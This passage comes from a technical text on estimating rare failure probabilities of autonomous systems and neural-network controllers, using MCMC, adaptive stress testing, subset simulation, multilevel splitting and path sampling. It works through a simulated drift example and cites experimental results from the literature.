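In Geyer's example, successive values of the chain have a correlation of 0.99, so the denominator is 199 and 10,000 steps are equivalent to about 50 independent draws. In the drift example with σ = 0.2, 10,000 steps are equivalent to about 40 independent values of any single push. The total drift decorrelates much faster, because one step changes it by about as much as it varies among failures. The effective sample size therefore depends on the quantity being averaged, and the same chain can estimate some averages precisely and others poorly.

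*Mixing* is the speed at which the chain becomes independent of its starting point and visits every region in the right proportion. The autocorrelations measure mixing well only if the chain has already visited every region.

### A chain that never crosses

In the two-sided drift problem, where a drift of 20 to either side is a failure, half of all failures are on the left. A random-walk chain that starts on the right can reach them only by changing the drift by at least 40 in a single step, because every trajectory in between is safe and has density zero. With σ = 0.2, the change in drift per step is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, so the probability of crossing in one step is below 10⁻³⁰⁰. With σ = 1, this probability is still below 10⁻¹⁵.

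The output shows no sign of the problem. The drift fluctuates around 21.1 with a standard deviation of 1.1 and no trend, the acceptance rate is reasonable, and the autocorrelations fade quickly. A well-mixed chain for the one-sided problem would give the same results. The chain has settled into the right distribution only for the part of the space where it started, which Geyer calls *pseudo-convergence*.

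More smoothing would help, but making the density at zero drift as high as at the failure boundary would require an ε of 25, and only about one sample in 400 would then be a failure. A better solution in this example is to occasionally propose flipping the sign of every push. The mirrored trajectory also fails and has the same density, so the chain always accepts it. But designing this move requires knowing about the failures on the left, and for a neural network the engineer usually has no such symmetry to rely on.

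### Parallel chains and R̂

A common check is to run several chains from different starts and compare them. Let W be the average variance within the chains and B the variance of the chains' averages. For long chains, the diagnostic *R̂* (R-hat) is approximately

R̂ = √(1 + B/W).

If all chains explore the same distribution, B is close to zero and R̂ is close to 1. In *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) showed that the traditional R̂ can miss problems when values have heavy tails or when the chains differ in spread instead of average. They proposed a rank-based version and, according to Margossian and Gelman, recommended a limit of 1.01. With a looser limit of 1.1, a run can stop too early. In a second example from *Convergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo*, R̂ fell below 1.1 within 100 steps, when the estimate of 1.109 still had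 a standard error of 0.111.

In the two-sided drift example, two chains on the left and two on the right give an R̂ of about 23 for the drift, a clear sign that the chains have not mixed. But R̂ for the failure score would be close to 1, because the score is the size of the drift and has the same distribution on both sides. Engineers should therefore also compute R̂ for the disturbances or for quantities that describe how the run failed. If all four chains start on the right, R̂ is close to 1 for every quantity. When each chain is equally likely to start on either side, all four start on the same side one time in eight. If only 5% of starts lead to a failure mode, four chains all miss it 81% of the time, and thirty chains all miss it 21% of the time.

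Researchers disagree about how much weight to give this check. Margossian and Gelman recommend at least three chains and warn that fear of a hidden mode can justify endless computation. Geyer prefers one very long run. He argues that comparing chains is worse than useless when nobody can ensure a start in every region, because agreement between the chains creates false confidence. For separate failure modes, Geyer's criticism is right, but a long run doesn't solve the problem. In the drift example, even an overnight run of a billion steps would not cross the gap, whereas several chains at least have a chance of starting in different modes. Moins, Arbel and colleagues call the diagnosis of convergence "an essentially unsolved problem" in *On the use of a local R̂ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic* (2022).

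If chains never move between modes, their samples can't be used to estimate how common each mode is, even when the starting points cover every mode. If the vehicle failed at a drift of 20 to the right or 22 to the left, about 15% of failures would be on the left. Running half of the chains on each side and pooling their samples would give an estimate of 50%.

### Finding a failing start

With small μ, waiting for plain simulation to produce a starting failure defeats the purpose of the chain. *Adaptive stress testing* looks for one with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Here the actions are the disturbances, and the simulator remains a black box. In the version that Lipkis and Agogino use, the reward at each step is

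log p(x_t) + c · (d_t − d_{t+1}) + (a bonus on reaching failure),

where d_t is the distance to failure and c a scaling constant. The first terms add up to the log density of all the disturbances. The distance terms cancel between steps and leave only c times the total progress toward failure, so they guide learning without changing which failure is best. With a large enough bonus, the highest total reward belongs to the most likely failure.

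In the drift example, this is the trajectory with 25 pushes of 0.8. Its log density is 8 lower than that of a run with no pushes, so if the bonus and the distance terms together were worth less than 8, the best strategy would be to do nothing. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes the same danger when no useful distance is available, since the program may learn to choose only likely disturbances and never find a failure. The paper instead uses an exploration algorithm called Go-Explore, which found failures at a simulated pedestrian crossing without using the distance between car and pedestrian, in scenarios that other reinforcement learning methods could not solve.

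Adaptive stress testing has also found failures in systems that are in real use or close to it. *Adaptive Stress Testing* applied it to a prototype of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, and found several categories of near mid-air collision. The researchers reported these to the development team. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) used it on a commercial self-driving truck system and found failures where plain Monte Carlo had found none.

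### Why the most likely failure is not typical

To avoid burn-in, Lipkis and Agogino start their chain at the most likely failure, which they describe as the region of highest probability mass. But a point of high density may not be where most of the probability is. *A Conceptual Introduction to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2017) explains that in high dimensions, there is far more volume away from the peak of a density than near it. Nearly all samples therefore come from the *typical set*, a region between the peak and the tails where the density is lower than at the peak but the volume is much larger.

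In the most likely failure of the drift example, all pushes are equal and their squares add up to 16. In a typical failure, the pushes average about 0.845 but vary almost as much as in ordinary operation, and their squares add up to about 42. The most likely failure has about 400,000 times the probability density of a typical one, yet a chain will practically never return to anything like it. With σ = 0.2, a chain that starts there needs on the order of a hundred steps to reach the variation of a typical failure, so a short burn-in is still useful. The most likely failure is nevertheless a good starting point, because it is already a failure and its pushes are biased in the required direction.

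For more complicated systems, even the direction can be misleading. *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) reports Katafygiotis and Zuev's analysis of strongly nonlinear, high-dimensional problems, in which the neighbourhood of the most central failure point may contribute little to the failure probability. Starting every chain from the same point also places them all in the same failure mode, a situation that R̂ cannot detect.

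### Experiments with gradient-based chains

Delecki and colleagues tested Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with the smoothed indicator on three simulated systems, using a variant that sets the length of each move automatically. In the first, a neural network with two layers of 32 neurons keeps a pendulum upright against random torques. In the second, a car approaches a pedestrian, with noise in the car's sensors and random changes in the pedestrian's walk. In the third, a neural network that imitates a table of precomputed actions controls a lunar lander with noisy instruments. For the lander, they used an optimisation method to choose each chain's starting point, because early tests had revealed several isolated failure modes. They compared the sampler with plain Monte Carlo and particle Gibbs, an MCMC method that doesn't use gradients.

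| System | Chains × samples | Failing share, Hamiltonian | Failing share, particle Gibbs | Failing share, plain Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 10 × 1,000 | 98% | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| Car and pedestrian | 20 × 1,000 | 78% | 17% | 0.05% |
| Lunar lander | 30 × 1,000 | 16% | 0.024% | 0.003% |

Only the last column estimates μ. The other shares depend on the smoothing and on how well the chains move, and they count correlated samples as separate failures. Gradients were also slow to compute, so the lander chains took 375 minutes, compared with 13 for plain Monte Carlo.

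The chains found kinds of failure that the baselines missed, including cases where the car had already stopped and the pedestrian walked into it. In the lander's most likely failure, the altimeter first reads slightly too low and then much too high, so the lander does not increase thrust when it needs to.

It is less clear whether the chains found failures in the right proportions. Plain Monte Carlo draws failures from q* exactly, so its average log-likelihood is a useful benchmark. For the pendulum, this average was −18.4, based on about 30 failures, while the Hamiltonian samples averaged −24.7. Within the Hamiltonian samples, falls in the negative direction averaged −17.4 and falls in the positive direction averaged −28.1. If the figures are comparable, about two thirds of the Hamiltonian failures were in the positive, less likely direction, compared with only about a tenth of the plain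 Monte Carlo failures. Chains that stay on the side where they start would produce this pattern. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) uses one measure for how well samples match the common failure modes and another for how much of the full variety of failures they cover. A sampler can do well on the second measure but badly on the first.

*A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (Dawson and Fan, 2023) samples from a different density, p(τ) · exp(J(τ)), where J is a cost that is high for bad outcomes. This density has no failure threshold, so the share of samples that fail depends on the scale of J. In the drift example, if J is the total drift, the pushes follow a normal distribution with mean 1, and 84% of samples fail. If J is half the drift, 7% fail. The method suits its purpose of finding severe, plausible failures and changing the design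 to prevent them, but its samples do not follow q*.

Dawson and Fan compared Langevin and random-walk moves on problems with up to 1,280 uncertain quantities, such as the wind field around a swarm of drones. They also tested neural-network controllers for an F-16 and a robot arm. Langevin moves converged in less than half as many steps, but computing gradients typically made each run take two to three times as long. The net gain is therefore clear only on the larger problems, where the advantage in steps was greater. They measured convergence by how quickly the repaired design improved on 100 random test cases, which does not show whether failures were sampled in the right proportions. In the follow-up, *RADIUM* (2024), sampling repaired controllers at random gave better results than optimising a single one by gradient descent, apparently because the samples were more diverse.

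Dawson and Fan also prove that the number of Langevin steps grows only polynomially with the number of dimensions. The proof requires the nominal log density to curve downward more strongly than the cost can curve upward outside a ball of radius R. If p is normal, this holds everywhere, so the sampled density can have only one peak. If the density has several peaks, R must be positive, and the bound in the appendix contains a factor exp(40LR²), where L limits the curvature of the cost. When L = R = 1, that factor is about 2 × 10¹⁷. The theorem therefore gives little assurance for a controller with several failure modes.

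### The missing probability

Even a perfectly mixed chain on q* does not reveal μ. Every state in the chain is a failure, so the share of failures is always 100%. The method is possible because μ cancels, but this also means that the chain's behavior does not depend on μ. Suppose that the vehicle in the drift example stays parked in nine out of ten runs and cannot fail in those. The failure probability drops from 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.17 × 10⁻⁶, but the failing trajectories, their proportions, and every step of a chain that starts from a failure stay the same.

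Lipkis and Agogino note more generally that samples from a distribution do not directly give its normalising constant. To recover μ, the engineer must link the failure distribution to one whose constant is known. The obvious choice is the nominal distribution, whose constant is 1. Subset simulation links the two through a series of rising thresholds, while path sampling and neural bridge sampling use smooth intermediate distributions.

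## Nested failure levels: subset simulation and multilevel splitting

*Subset simulation*, which Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced in 2001, estimates a small failure probability as a product of larger ones. A chance of one in 31,600 is hard to measure directly, but it equals the product of four chances of one in ten and one of about one in three, and a few thousand runs are enough to measure each of these well. The method needs a failure score but no gradients or importance weights. It is closely related to *multilevel splitting*, which goes back to Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris's 1951 work on particle transmission. The weight-free method that did so well on Botev and Kroese's road network belongs to the same family.

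### A product of common events

Take thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K, where L_K is the real threshold γ, and set L₀ = −∞. A run that reaches one threshold has also reached all the lower ones, so the definition of conditional probability gives

μ = P₁ · P₂ · … · P_K, with P_k = P(f(τ) ≥ L_k | f(τ) ≥ L_{k−1}).

Each threshold defines an intermediate distribution π_k, the nominal distribution restricted to runs that score at least L_k, then rescaled. Its normalising constant is the probability of reaching L_k, so P_k is the ratio of two successive constants. The first constant is 1 and the last is μ.

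Subset simulation estimates the factors one after another:

1. Draw N trajectories from the nominal distribution and compute their failure scores.
2. Set the next threshold so that a share ρ of the runs reach it. If this is above γ, use γ.
3. Keep the runs that reach the threshold as *seeds*. From each seed, run a Metropolis–Hastings chain that rejects every candidate below the threshold, until there are N trajectories again.
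4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the threshold equals γ.
5. Multiply ρ^(K−1) by the share of the last population that reaches γ.

Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, give 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for ρ. Each step becomes a rare-event problem of its own if the thresholds are too far apart, and the method needs many populations if they are too close.

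The chains need little or no burn-in because the runs from π_{k−1} that reach L_k already have the distribution π_k, which the new chains should sample from. Starting each level's chains from the previous level's runs also solves the problem of finding a first failure, since the chains move from ordinary runs to near misses and then to failures.

With ρ = 0.1 and large populations, the drift example takes five populations:

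| Population | Next threshold | Share that reaches it | Running estimate | N × relative variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 6.4 | 10% | 10⁻¹ | 9 |
| Drift at least 6.4 | 11.6 | 10% | 10⁻² | 9 |
| Drift at least 11.6 | 15.5 | 10% | 10⁻³ | 9 |
| Drift at least 15.5 | 18.6 | 10% | 10⁻⁴ | 9 |
| Drift at least 18.6 | 20 | 32% | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 |

The last column uses the formula for plain Monte Carlo, (1 − P_k)/P_k. If the runs were independent, the relative variances of the factors would add to about 38/N. (Adaptive thresholds fix the shares at 10% and move the random error into the thresholds, but to a first approximation the total is the same.) A relative error of 10% then requires N ≈ 3,800. Since the seeds count as part of the next population, the total is about 17,600 simulations, compared with 3.16 million for plain Monte Carlo and 450 for the well-chosen importance sampling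 proposal.

The advantage over plain Monte Carlo grows as failures become rarer. Each tenfold drop in μ adds one population and increases the relative variance by 9/N, so the number of runs needed for a given relative error grows roughly with the square of log μ, compared with 1/μ for plain Monte Carlo. At μ = 10⁻⁹, a 10% error would take about 66,000 simulations if the runs within each level were independent, compared with 100 billion for plain Monte Carlo.

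### Moving within a level

Most practical difficulties arise in the chain inside each level. According to *Approximate Bayesian Computation by Subset Simulation* (2014), Au and Beck could not use the ordinary Metropolis algorithm because it rejects essentially all candidates in high dimensions. Their modified version accepts or rejects a change to each random input separately, and only then runs the simulator to check the threshold. It works well with 1,000 to 10,000 inputs.

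When the disturbances are independent standard normal variables, there is a simpler move. Au and Zhou, in *Adaptive proposal length scale in Subset Simulation*, describe it as conditional sampling, with a single correlation parameter a to choose:

x′_t = a · x_t + √(1 − a²) · ξ_t,

where ξ_t is fresh standard normal noise. The new disturbance again has variance a² + (1 − a²) = 1, and the move leaves the nominal distribution unchanged. The density ratio therefore drops out of the acceptance rule, and the chain accepts every candidate that reaches the threshold. A change of variables can turn many other disturbances into standard normal ones.

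In the drift example, this move also makes the number of pushes irrelevant. It changes the total drift S to aS + √(1 − a²) · 5η, where η is standard normal. With 2,500 pushes and a threshold still four standard deviations from the mean, the drift divided by its standard deviation would follow the same chain.

### What the correlation costs

With ρ = 0.1, each seed produces ten successive states. Let r_k be the autocorrelation, k steps apart, of the indicator of reaching the next threshold. For chains of m states, the variance of the estimated share increases by the factor

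1 + 2 · Σ (1 − k/m) · r_k, summed over k from 1 to m − 1.

For a = 0.8 in the drift example, r₁ is about 0.4 in the second population and 0.6 in the fourth. The correlation rises because, with a fixed step size, more candidates fall below the threshold as the level rises, so the chain repeats its current trajectory more often. If r₁ has a typical value of 0.5 and the correlation halves with each further step, the factor is 2.6, compared with 10 if all ten states were identical. The factor applies to every population except the first, whose runs are independent, so the total relative variance rises from 38/N to about 85/N. Reaching the 10% error now takes about 39,000 simulations.

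This calculation still leaves out the error from shared ancestry. After several levels, many runs descend from the same ancestor, so separate chains are not independent and an error at one level can carry over to the next. In the extreme case, where errors are perfectly correlated across levels, the relative standard deviations add instead of the variances, and the independent-run figure of 38/N would become 181/N.

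### Replacing one run at a time

*Adaptive multilevel splitting* is a broader name for the same procedure with thresholds set from the runs themselves. Its *last-particle* form removes only the lowest-scoring run in each round. It then copies one of the other N − 1 runs, moves the copy by MCMC while keeping its score above that of the removed run, and multiplies the running estimate by 1 − 1/N. It stops when all runs fail.

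The ideal case, in which every replacement is an independent draw from the right distribution, has an exact solution. Measure a run's progress by −log P(f ≥ its score). If the score has a continuous distribution, this quantity is exponentially distributed with mean 1 under p, whatever the system. The smallest of N such values has mean 1/N. An exponential variable has no memory, so the gap to the next removed run also has mean 1/N, and so on until the total reaches −log μ. The number of rounds J is therefore Poisson distributed with mean −N log μ. For the estimate μ̂ = (1 − 1/N)^J, it follows that

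E[μ̂] = μ and Var(μ̂)/μ² = μ^(−1/N) − 1 ≈ −log μ / N.

In the drift example, −log μ is 10.4, so a 10% error takes about 1,040 runs and 10,700 replacements. That is a third fewer simulations than ideal subset simulation with ρ = 0.1. But this comparison counts each replacement as one simulation, and a copy usually needs many MCMC steps before it is nearly independent of its original. The rounds must also run one after another, so an engineer with a large cluster may prefer to remove many runs at once.

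### Restarting from a crossing state

An MCMC move simulates the whole run again, whereas the older form of splitting keeps the run up to the point where it first crosses a level. The program saves the simulation state at that point, copies it, and continues each copy with new disturbances. Each continuation is an exact draw from the nominal distribution given the history, so there is no step size to tune and no proposal to reject.

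The simulator must save and restore its complete state, including the controller's memory, and the score must be available during the run. The run must also have some randomness left after the crossing. If a failure depends mainly on the starting position, as it did for the verified MountainCar network, restarting cannot produce a different run, but MCMC can change the starting position.

The score should account for the time left in a run. In the drift example, a vehicle that has drifted by 10 has a 1.3% chance of ending at 20 or more if 5 steps have passed, but only about a 4 in a million chance if 20 steps have passed. A level based on the drift alone treats these two states alike, and most of its copies go to runs that have practically no time left to fail. The ideal score would be the probability of failure from the current state, but computing it at the initial state would already give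 μ.

### Which versions are unbiased

With thresholds fixed in advance, the product estimate is unbiased for any population size, even if the chains mix badly. Suppose that each new population consists of N uniformly random copies of the surviving runs, and that every copy makes a fixed number of MCMC steps. Then, for any quantity h, the running estimate times the population's average of h equals, in expectation, the average of h · 1{f ≥ L_k} under the nominal distribution. Removing the runs below the next threshold and copying the rest preserves this equality, and so does an MCMC step, because π_k is its stationary distribution. Setting h = 1 at the last level shows that the expected value of the estimate is μ. If no run reaches the next threshold, the estimate is zero, and these zeros must be included when estimates are averaged.

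Adaptive thresholds are chosen using the same runs they divide, so this argument no longer applies. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2015 result by Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset that adaptive splitting is still unbiased if sampling from the intermediate distributions is perfect and the score has a continuous distribution. Under these conditions, the average estimate is exactly μ if each adaptive threshold is the score of the best discarded run. If the threshold is instead the score of the worst surviving run, each adaptive level multiplies the average estimate by ρN/(ρN − 1), an increase of about 1% for N = 1,000 and ρ = 0.1.

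With real MCMC moves, the adaptive version is only *consistent*, meaning that its error vanishes as the population grows. Kanjilal and Bect measured the bias by estimating the probability that the product of two standard normal variables exceeds 12 in absolute value, which is 1.35 × 10⁻⁶. They repeated each experiment 10,000 times with ρ = 0.2. The average estimate was 13% too high with 500 runs per level, 7% with 1,000, 4% with 2,000 and 2% with 4,000, so the bias roughly halved each time the number of runs doubled. It was always much smaller than the random error, which was still 49% with 4,000 runs per level.

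Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues proved in 2016 that the restarting form's estimate stays unbiased with adaptive thresholds, for any number of runs and any score. For the proof to apply, the algorithm must remove every run whose highest score is at or below the level, including ties, and each copy must keep its history up to the first step strictly above the level. These details are easy to get wrong in a program that advances in discrete steps.

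| Version | Status | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds, MCMC moves | Unbiased | Number and size of steps fixed in advance |
| Adaptive thresholds, perfect sampling | Unbiased | Continuous score |
| Adaptive thresholds, MCMC moves | Consistent | Population must be large |
| Adaptive thresholds, restarts | Unbiased | Exact restoring of states, correct treatment of ties |

### Neural networks with known answers

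Webb and colleagues tested adaptive splitting on neural networks that classify a single input instead of controlling a machine over time. The first network predicts from six inputs whether two cars will collide. It is small enough to verify formally, and of its 500 stated properties, 172 can be violated and 328 cannot. For each property, they estimated the probability that an input drawn uniformly from the permitted range violates it.

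The experiments used N = 10,000, ρ = 0.1 and 1,000 Metropolis–Hastings steps per run at each level. Splitting found a violation for all 172 properties that had one and returned zero for the other 328. Plain Monte Carlo with ten billion samples missed eight of the rarest violations. The two methods agreed where plain Monte Carlo found enough violations for a reliable estimate. Plain Monte Carlo took about three minutes per property, and splitting took about three seconds.

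Splitting was fast in this experiment partly because the network can be evaluated so quickly. With these settings, each level takes up to ten million evaluations. On a driving simulator that needs a minute per run, one level could take up to 19 years on a single machine, so the result is weak evidence of how the method performs with the few thousand runs such a simulator allows.

Webb and colleagues also found in their experiments that large values of ρ introduced a bias, particularly for rare violations and short chains. They settled on 0.1, although in theory removing fewer runs at a time, which means a larger ρ, reduces the variance. A probability of 10⁻⁶ takes 6 levels with ρ = 0.1 but 20 with ρ = 0.5, so errors from imperfect mixing can accumulate over more levels when ρ is larger. Longer chains helped when ρ was large, but increasing the population from 1,000 to 100,000 made no discernible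 difference.

Experiments on networks that classify small images changed every pixel by a random amount up to a limit ε and estimated how often the predicted class changed. On handwritten digits, chains of 250 steps gave acceptable accuracy and chains of 1,000 gave high accuracy. Colour images, which had about four times as many inputs, needed longer chains for a similar result. The method also agreed with plain Monte Carlo on a network with about two million weights, although only 300 runs fitted into memory at once. Each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes, compared with about an hour for plain Monte Carlo.

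In another experiment, Webb and colleagues tracked a digit classifier as it was trained to resist changes of up to ε = 0.1. The training also reduced the probability of errors for ε = 0.2, but for ε = 0.3, robustness began to decline after about 20 passes through the training data. A yes-or-no certificate for ε = 0.1 would not have shown either effect.

If no violation exists, adaptive splitting would never end, because the thresholds approach the highest possible score without reaching γ. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report zero. In the training experiment, the minimum was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. A reported zero guarantees only that the algorithm's final estimate would have been below this minimum. If the chains have missed a separate region of violations, μ itself can be far above it.

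### Misleading failure scores

Raising the threshold in stages can work where a single chain fails. In the two-sided drift problem, with the size of the drift as the score, the nominal population contains runs on both sides. The first threshold for ρ = 0.1 is 8.2, and about as many runs reach it on the left as on the right. The two groups then move toward 20 separately, so no chain has to cross the gap between them.

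This works because the ratio of near misses between the two sides is about the same as the ratio of failures. In 2019, Karl Breitung published counterexamples in which the two ratios differ. Kanjilal and Bect study a function with the same defect. It has two standard normal inputs, θ₁ and θ₂, and the system fails if θ₁ ≥ 4 or θ₂ ≥ 5. The total failure probability is 3.19 × 10⁻⁵, and 99% of it comes from θ₁ ≥ 4. But the score rises steeply with θ₂ at first and slowly afterwards, while with θ₁ it rises slowly until 3.5 and steeply after that.

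When the threshold is 0.3 below failure, the surviving runs are those with θ₂ ≥ 2 or θ₁ ≥ 3.7. Only about 0.5% of them, two or three in a population of 500, have θ₁ ≥ 3.7, although nearly all real failures lie in that direction. If these few runs die out, the population ends up entirely at θ₂ ≥ 5, and the estimate is around 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, about 110 times too low.

Kanjilal and Bect repeated the experiment 10,000 times for each setting, with ρ = 0.2. The last column of the table gives the relative error of plain Monte Carlo with the same number of evaluations, according to the usual formula.

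| Method | Runs per level | Evaluations | Average estimate | Spread relative to the average | Plain Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subset simulation | 500 | 4,527 | 3.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 290% | 263% |
| Directional, good partition | 500 | 4,816 | 3.61 × 10⁻⁵ | 133% | 255% |
| Directional, poor partition | 500 | 5,093 | 3.51 × 10⁻⁵ | 296% | 248% |
| Subset simulation | 4,000 | 29,347 | 3.26 × 10⁻⁵ | 92% | 103% |
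| Directional, good partition | 4,000 | 37,845 | 3.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 40% | 91% |
| Directional, poor partition | 4,000 | 39,787 | 3.27 × 10⁻⁵ | 96% | 89% |

With this score, subset simulation had no real advantage over plain Monte Carlo. Its average estimate was almost exactly right, but most runs grossly underestimated μ, and a few that happened to keep the right ancestors overestimated it enough to compensate. An engineer who runs the algorithm once will therefore probably get an estimate that is far too low, even though the algorithm is nearly unbiased.

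Rescaling the score does not help, because adaptive thresholds depend only on how the score ranks the runs, but a score that ranks them differently can. Suppose the score were the larger of θ₁/4 and θ₂/5, which reaches 1 for exactly the same failures. Halfway to failure, about 79% of the surviving runs would then have θ₁ ≥ 2, and the population would move toward the main failure region. For a neural-network controller, however, nobody knows in advance how far each kind of near miss is from failure in terms of probability.

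Kanjilal and Bect respond with the *directional* method in the table. It divides the space of disturbances into cones around the origin and gives each cone its own thresholds, so that runs in one direction cannot crowd out runs in another. The good partition separates the two failure regions, but the poor one puts the main region in the same cone as half of the smaller one, so the original problem returns. Without prior knowledge, a simple choice is to divide the space by the sign of each disturbance, but 25 pushes give 33.5 million cones. For future work, Kanjilal and Bect suggest starting with ordinary subset simulation and using a clustering algorithm to propose the cones.

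*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025) combines the rising levels with importance sampling and refines a set of proposals to reduce the risk of missing a failure mode. Both approaches still have to find a region before they can preserve it.

Losing a failure mode does not always make the estimate of μ inaccurate. The example with the product of two normal variables has four equally likely failure regions, and subset simulation often ended up in only some of them. Its estimate of μ stayed reasonable because the conditional probabilities are the same in all four. The directional method found all four regions, but its random error was somewhat larger, 59% instead of 49% with 4,000 runs per level, because it had to estimate four thresholds from the same number of runs. An engineer who wants to repair the controller may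 still prefer the directional method, since they cannot tell from the estimate of μ which failures are missing.

### Subset simulation for driving systems

For a self-driving car, the choice of score affects which failures the levels reach. Minor contacts in dense traffic are accompanied by many near misses, while a severe crash at high speed may have few. *Efficient Injury Risk Assessment for Automated Driving Systems Using Subset Simulation* (Gyllenhammar, 2025) addresses injuries, not only collisions, and notes that scenario-based tests have particular trouble finding rare cases with severe consequences. A score based only on distance would make this worse, because it gives a scrape and a fatal crash the same score.

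Ji, Xu and colleagues applied subset simulation to black-box driving systems in 2025. According to *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026), their method learns a distribution of traffic situations from recorded car-following data, simulates situations drawn from it, and gives each a risk score. Subset simulation then estimates the failure probability, using an adaptive MCMC algorithm to generate more dangerous situations at each level.

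Song and colleagues presented this and 16 other testing methods to 21 practitioners at a large car company. The practitioners said they already used similar techniques, but considered the high dimension of realistic traffic situations a key limitation. The drift example and Au and Beck's results with thousands of inputs suggest that a large number of random inputs is not necessarily an obstacle in itself. In the drift example, though, the pushes affect the outcome only through their sum, which is what the score measures. In traffic, failures can depend on many combinations of speeds, gaps and reactions, and a single risk score has to rank them all.

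## Recovering the probability along a smooth path

Subset simulation connects the nominal distribution to the failure distribution through a series of hard thresholds. A smooth path instead penalizes safe runs, gradually increasing the penalty until only failures remain, so the sampler can use gradients. Another method skips the intermediate distributions and estimates μ from failures alone, but it works only if the engineer already knows a good deal about how the system fails.

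### Estimating 1/μ from failures alone

A chain on the failure distribution moves in the same way whatever the value of μ, but the nominal density of the failures it visits does carry information about μ. If the vehicle in the drift example stays parked in nine runs out of ten, every failing trajectory has a tenth of its former density. The *reciprocal estimator* makes use of this. Choose any density v that integrates to one and is zero on safe trajectories. Then

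E_{q*}[v(τ)/p(τ)] = ∫ [v(τ)/p(τ)] · [p(τ)/μ] dτ = 1/μ.

The average of v/p over the chain therefore estimates 1/μ. With N independent failures, its relative variance is

(μ · ∫ v(τ)²/p(τ) dτ − 1) / N,

which is zero when v is the failure distribution itself. As in importance sampling, the engineer needs a known density that resembles q*. But v is now in the numerator, so the condition on the tails is reversed. *Computational methods for Bayesian model choice* (2009) points out that v must have lighter tails than the target, whereas an importance sampling proposal needs heavier ones.

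A density that works well as a proposal can therefore work poorly as v. In the drift example, the proposal with a mean push of 0.8 needs about 450 runs for a 10% error. If we restrict the same density to failing trajectories and use it as v, the relative variance is about 1,100 per sample, so a 10% error requires more than 110,000 independent failures. This v gives too much density to very large drifts, which the chain almost never visits.

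Gudmundsson and Hult (2012), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Computing Rare-Event Probabilities*, found a problem where the shortcut works extremely well. They add up n independent, nonnegative steps from a heavy-tailed distribution, one in which extreme values are fairly common, and ask how often the sum exceeds a high threshold. Such a sum is usually large because one step is enormous. They therefore take v to be the nominal distribution restricted to cases where a single step exceeds the threshold. The probability of that event, P(B), has a simple formula, and the estimate becomes

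μ̂ = P(B) / (share of sampled failures that lie in B).

With five steps and a threshold of 25, about 70% of failures contained such a step. With a threshold of 50,000, 99.98% did, and the estimate of 2.00 × 10⁻⁹ varied by 0.0035% between batches. Estimates from an importance sampling method designed for the same problem varied by 0.1% in the same computing time. Gudmundsson and Hult prove that the relative variance tends to zero as the event becomes rarer.

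However, an estimate with a small spread can still be wrong. In one experiment with a random number of steps, their method gave 1.149%, while importance sampling and plain Monte Carlo gave 1.087% and 1.089%. The gap is about 15 times the spread they report for their method, and they do not discuss it. They do warn that inverting the estimate of 1/μ introduces bias and can make the variance infinite.

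The drift example has no convenient choice of B like a single enormous step. If B were the failures with a drift between 20 and 21, which make up 58% of all failures, 73 independent failures would give a 10% error, but P(B) would be as hard to compute as μ. The estimator also misses any failure mode that neither the chain nor v covers.

### The harmonic mean

The best-known version of the reciprocal estimator comes from Bayesian statistics. The unknown constant there is the *evidence*, the average of a likelihood L over a prior, and a Markov chain supplies samples from the posterior, which is proportional to prior times likelihood. In 1994, Newton and Raftery used the prior as v. The prior then cancels, and the estimate of the evidence is the harmonic mean of the sampled likelihoods, which requires no extra design or simulation.

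For a failure probability, the nominal distribution acts as the prior and the failure indicator as the likelihood L. Every sampled failure then has L = 1, so the estimate is 1 whatever the true probability. The identity does not apply because the nominal distribution assigns nonzero probability to safe trajectories, where L = 0.

Smoothing the indicator makes the identity valid but not useful. Suppose the chain samples from the smooth target of Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, p(τ)L(τ), where L(τ) = exp(−Δ(τ)²/(2ε)) and Δ is the distance by which a run misses failure. The harmonic mean estimates the normalising constant of this density, and multiplying it by the share of samples that fail gives an estimate of μ. In the drift example, the variance of 1/L is infinite for every ε up to 25. With ε = 0.1, a run without any drift would contribute e²⁰⁰⁰ to the average of 1/L. Such runs determine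 the true average, but the chain never visits them. With 10,000 samples, the estimate of μ would typically be above 10%, while the true value is 3.17 × 10⁻⁵.

*Approximating evidence via bounded harmonic means* (Naderi, Robert and colleagues, 2025) reviews three decades of repairs, most of which confine v to a region where the ratio stays bounded. Its proposed method uses half of the samples to cover the high-density region with non-overlapping ellipsoids and the other half to compute the estimate. *Learnt harmonic mean estimator* (2021) instead fits v by machine learning, which Naderi and colleagues consider computationally demanding, and unstable when the fit is poor.

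These fixes work poorly for failure distributions. If an ellipsoid contains safe trajectories, v is positive where q* is zero, and the method overestimates μ. To avoid this, an engineer would have to fit the ellipsoids inside a failure region of unknown shape, possibly in hundreds of dimensions.

### Path sampling

*Path sampling* avoids this by starting from the nominal distribution, whose constant is known. Let Δ(τ) again be the distance by which a run misses failure, with Δ = 0 for failures, and define a family of densities

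p_β(τ) = p(τ) · exp(−β · Δ(τ)) / z(β).

The strength β sets the penalty on safe runs. At β = 0 there is no penalty and z(0) = 1. As β grows without limit, only failures keep any weight and z(β) tends to μ. Differentiating the logarithm of z(β) = ∫ p(τ) · exp(−βΔ(τ)) dτ gives

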